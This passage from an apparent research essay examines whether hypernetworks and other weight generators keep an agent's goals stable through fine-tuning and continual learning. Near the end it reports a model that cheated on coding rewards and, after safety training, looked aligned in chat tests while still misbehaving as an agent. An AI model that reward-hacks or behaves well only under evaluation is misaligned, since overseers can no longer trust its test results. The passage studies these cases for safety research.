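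CPPNs that were evolved only in the youngest nervous system, or only in the oldest, generally failed at other ages. For instance, some animals spun continuously or did not respond instead of following the stripes. CPPNs that were evolved at three, five or fifteen ages, with the same total number of trials, generally worked throughout development, including at ages not tested during evolution. In the second kind of animal, all five runs that used three ages produced reliable stripe-following throughout development.

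The wiring changed a great deal. Some networks became sparser with age while others stayed dense, and some relied on the newer neurons while others worked about as well without them. A generator can therefore keep a behaviour stable while the weights change. Similarly, an agent could keep the same goal even if its weights changed completely.

The behaviour lasted when evolution selected for it at several ages. A compact generator alone did not provide this stability, because the CPPNs evolved at a single age were also compact. The successful CPPNs also received the animal's changing age as an input, while the single-age ones received a fixed value, so the experiment does not show how much each difference contributed. Fehrman and colleagues did not compare the CPPNs with directly encoded controllers. They also did not test for proxy goals, so an animal that approached the light might have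 been following some other cue that always accompanied it.

### Training after the generator has finished

The geometry's protection ends when training changes the weights directly. Training can then move the weights in any of the 10,000 directions, and nothing pulls them back towards weights the generator can produce. Most proposals that compare a generator to a genome include this kind of direct weight training.

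Later training can easily weaken a language model's dispositions. According to *SafeTune* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when it uses LoRA. Restricting training to a few directions is therefore not enough to prevent this.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes an explanation that also exposes a weakness in the 1% calculation. The paper assumes that a model's safe behaviour depends on a few very sensitive directions in weight space. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task at first moves the weights almost perpendicular to these directions, so it looks safe, but the gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the loss bends their path towards the sensitive directions. Early in training, the distance moved along these directions grows with the square of training time t. The harm grows with the square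 of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by 16.

*LSSF* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, in which the directions that matter for safety remained largely unchanged during fine-tuning and were separate from those for general abilities. Its method uses these directions to restore safe behaviour after fine-tuning. The two accounts differ on whether ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the sensitive directions, and the answer may depend on the model and the data.

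### Training the generator on new tasks

A developer can avoid direct training by continuing to train the generator. In *Continual learning with hypernetworks*, von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019) used one hypernetwork to generate the weights for a series of tasks. Each task has its own short code, and the hypernetwork turns the code into a complete set of weights. Learning a new task changes the hypernetwork, which could alter the weights it generates for all the earlier codes. To prevent this, the training minimises

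loss on the new task + β · average squared change in the weights for earlier tasks

where β sets how strongly to protect the earlier tasks. The second term needs only the old codes and a copy of the hypernetwork from before the new task, so the developer does not have to keep the old training data.

With this penalty, the hypernetwork learned 100 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels in a different order, and its performance on the early ones hardly declined. The hypernetwork had no more parameters than the network it generated. On a series of photograph-recognition tasks, it forgot almost nothing with the penalty and a great deal without it. The penalty protected the old behaviour, and the generator made that easy because the penalty had to preserve only one set of weights per task.

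The hypernetwork also needs the right code. On five tasks that each required telling two digits apart, it averaged 99.8% accuracy when the experimenters supplied the code. When it had to choose the code from the picture alone, by picking the one that gave the most confident answer, accuracy fell to 69.5%. Similarly, an agent with different values for different circumstances could still have the right values for a situation but fail to recognise that they apply.

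Later work confirms that such a penalty helps and shows some of its limits. In *CLASP*, Gromski, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork to generate LoRA updates for a model that generates images. Each update teaches the model one new concept, such as a particular toy. Over ten concepts, similarity to the reference photographs fell by an average of 0.006, compared with 0.136 for ordinary fine-tuning on one concept after another. After fifty concepts, however, the similarity score for the first ten had fallen from 0.617 to 0.557. Ten LoRA updates trained and stored separately scored 0.595, and later training cannot lower that score.

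The penalty also protected only the abilities it was applied to. The same hypernetwork learned to put each object in a chosen part of the picture, but Gromski and colleagues did not apply the penalty to this ability because doing so had made the results worse. Over fifty concepts, the overlap between the chosen area and the object's actual position fell from 0.71 to 0.55. Similarly, a developer who protects an agent's main goal might lose a side constraint that nobody thought to include.

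Some reports of perfect memory involve an easier problem than learning tasks in sequence. *Context Channel Capacity* (Cheng, 2026) reports that a hypernetwork trained on the five digit-pair tasks together reached 98.8% accuracy with no forgetting, while ordinary training on one task after another ended at 18.7%. This shows that one generator can hold five sets of weights, but it doesn't test whether the generator can keep them while it learns something new.

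These were mostly tests of image recognition and drawing. Researchers have also used hypernetworks to generate policies for reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same kind of penalty as a way to reduce forgetting there. Less forgetting would not establish that an agent's goal was stable, because an agent that keeps performing an old task could still be pursuing a proxy.

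### Values with many exceptions

A small generator has limited room for special cases. For example, a generator with 100 parameters of 16 bits each holds 1,600 bits. Identifying one exceptional situation among a million takes about 20 bits, so the generator could list only about 80 unrelated exceptions one by one, even if it stored nothing else. A generator that produces a learner avoids this limit, because the learner can pick up exceptions from experience.

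In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues measured this kind of loss for skills. Their genome divides neurons into types and specifies how strongly each type tends to connect to each other type. Networks generated with fewer types performed worse, an effect the researchers compare to the blurring of a heavily compressed photograph. In networks that controlled a simulated four-legged animal, performance declined gradually as the number of types decreased, then fell quickly at around 16 types.

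Chance determines the exact connections in this model, so the same genome produces different individuals. When Lachi and colleagues generated 100 controllers from one genome, they varied widely in how well they handled a body with normal or long legs. This variety can be useful in nature, since some individuals may survive a sudden change. A developer who wants every copy of an agent to have the same values would need to remove the randomness or test each copy.

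A generator that drops exceptions might lose little if values depend on only a few numbers, as the argument for a low-dimensional bottleneck proposes. Otherwise, the simplified values could be dangerous because they would be nearly right. A rule such as "keep promises" works in most situations, so an agent that followed it without exceptions would pass most tests.

A developer could add a direct channel, a set of weights that training adjusts one by one, as HybrID does after its generative stage. But training may then rely on this channel for everything. Cheng describes a system that received 4,842 numbers representing its current weights and 32 representing the task. The researchers intended the 32 numbers to determine how the weights changed. Giving the system the wrong task did not change its accuracy, while randomising its starting weights reduced accuracy by 40 percentage points. Training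 had stored what the system learned in the starting weights, and the system did not use the task numbers.

Adding a source of exceptions also does not ensure that the agent will follow them. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on questions with three conflicting answers: one from its original training, one from a hypernetwork-generated LoRA update, and one from the prompt. The model followed the prompt in 57% of cases, the update in 27% and its original training in 9%. Swapping the statements in the prompt and the update hardly changed the overall proportions, so the model's choice depended more on where a statement came from than on its content. The study tested facts, not values, but a general rule stored in one place could similarly override an exception stored in another.

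### What a developer could do

The choice of what to generate depends on what is likely to change. The grid-world experiments with swapped controls suggest that a generated reward function suits an agent that may get a new body or learning algorithm. If mistakes during learning would be dangerous, the developer could generate a policy that works immediately, perhaps with a reward function for later learning. A generated learning process leaves the most room for exceptions, but it also leaves the most room for experience to change the goal.

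If the agent needs a direct channel for exceptions, the developer should keep it small and check what it does. One check is to replace the generated part with the output for a different task, as in Cheng's test. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the direct channel is controlling more than the exceptions. Another check is to switch off the direct channel and see whether only the exceptions disappear.

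Testing one generated agent is not enough to approve its generator. *vSFT* (2026) describes how hypernetworks can already turn a piece of text into a LoRA update for a language model or an agent, so one generator can produce a different set of weights for every text. Any change to the generator could affect all of its outputs. The developer should save the outputs that passed earlier tests, penalise departures from them, and repeat the tests after each change.

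The tests should resemble the agent's actual work and include situations in which the intended goal and likely proxies require different actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that became misaligned after learning to cheat on its training rewards in coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. The developer would have been wrong to take the stable chat results as evidence of stable values.

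Finally, the developer should find out which goal the agent has before protecting it. A penalty on changes to the generated weights preserves whatever they currently do. In Elliott and colleagues' maze, the mouse headed for the corner before it learned to go to the cheese. Protecting its weights then would have preserved the wrong goal, and the agent would have passed any test of whether its behaviour was stable. A way to remove a goal is therefore as important as a way to keep one. *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025) uses a hypernetwork designed to let a developer delete a selected task while keeping the others. Deleting a goal may be harder than deleting a task, because the same goal can affect what an agent does in all of its tasks.
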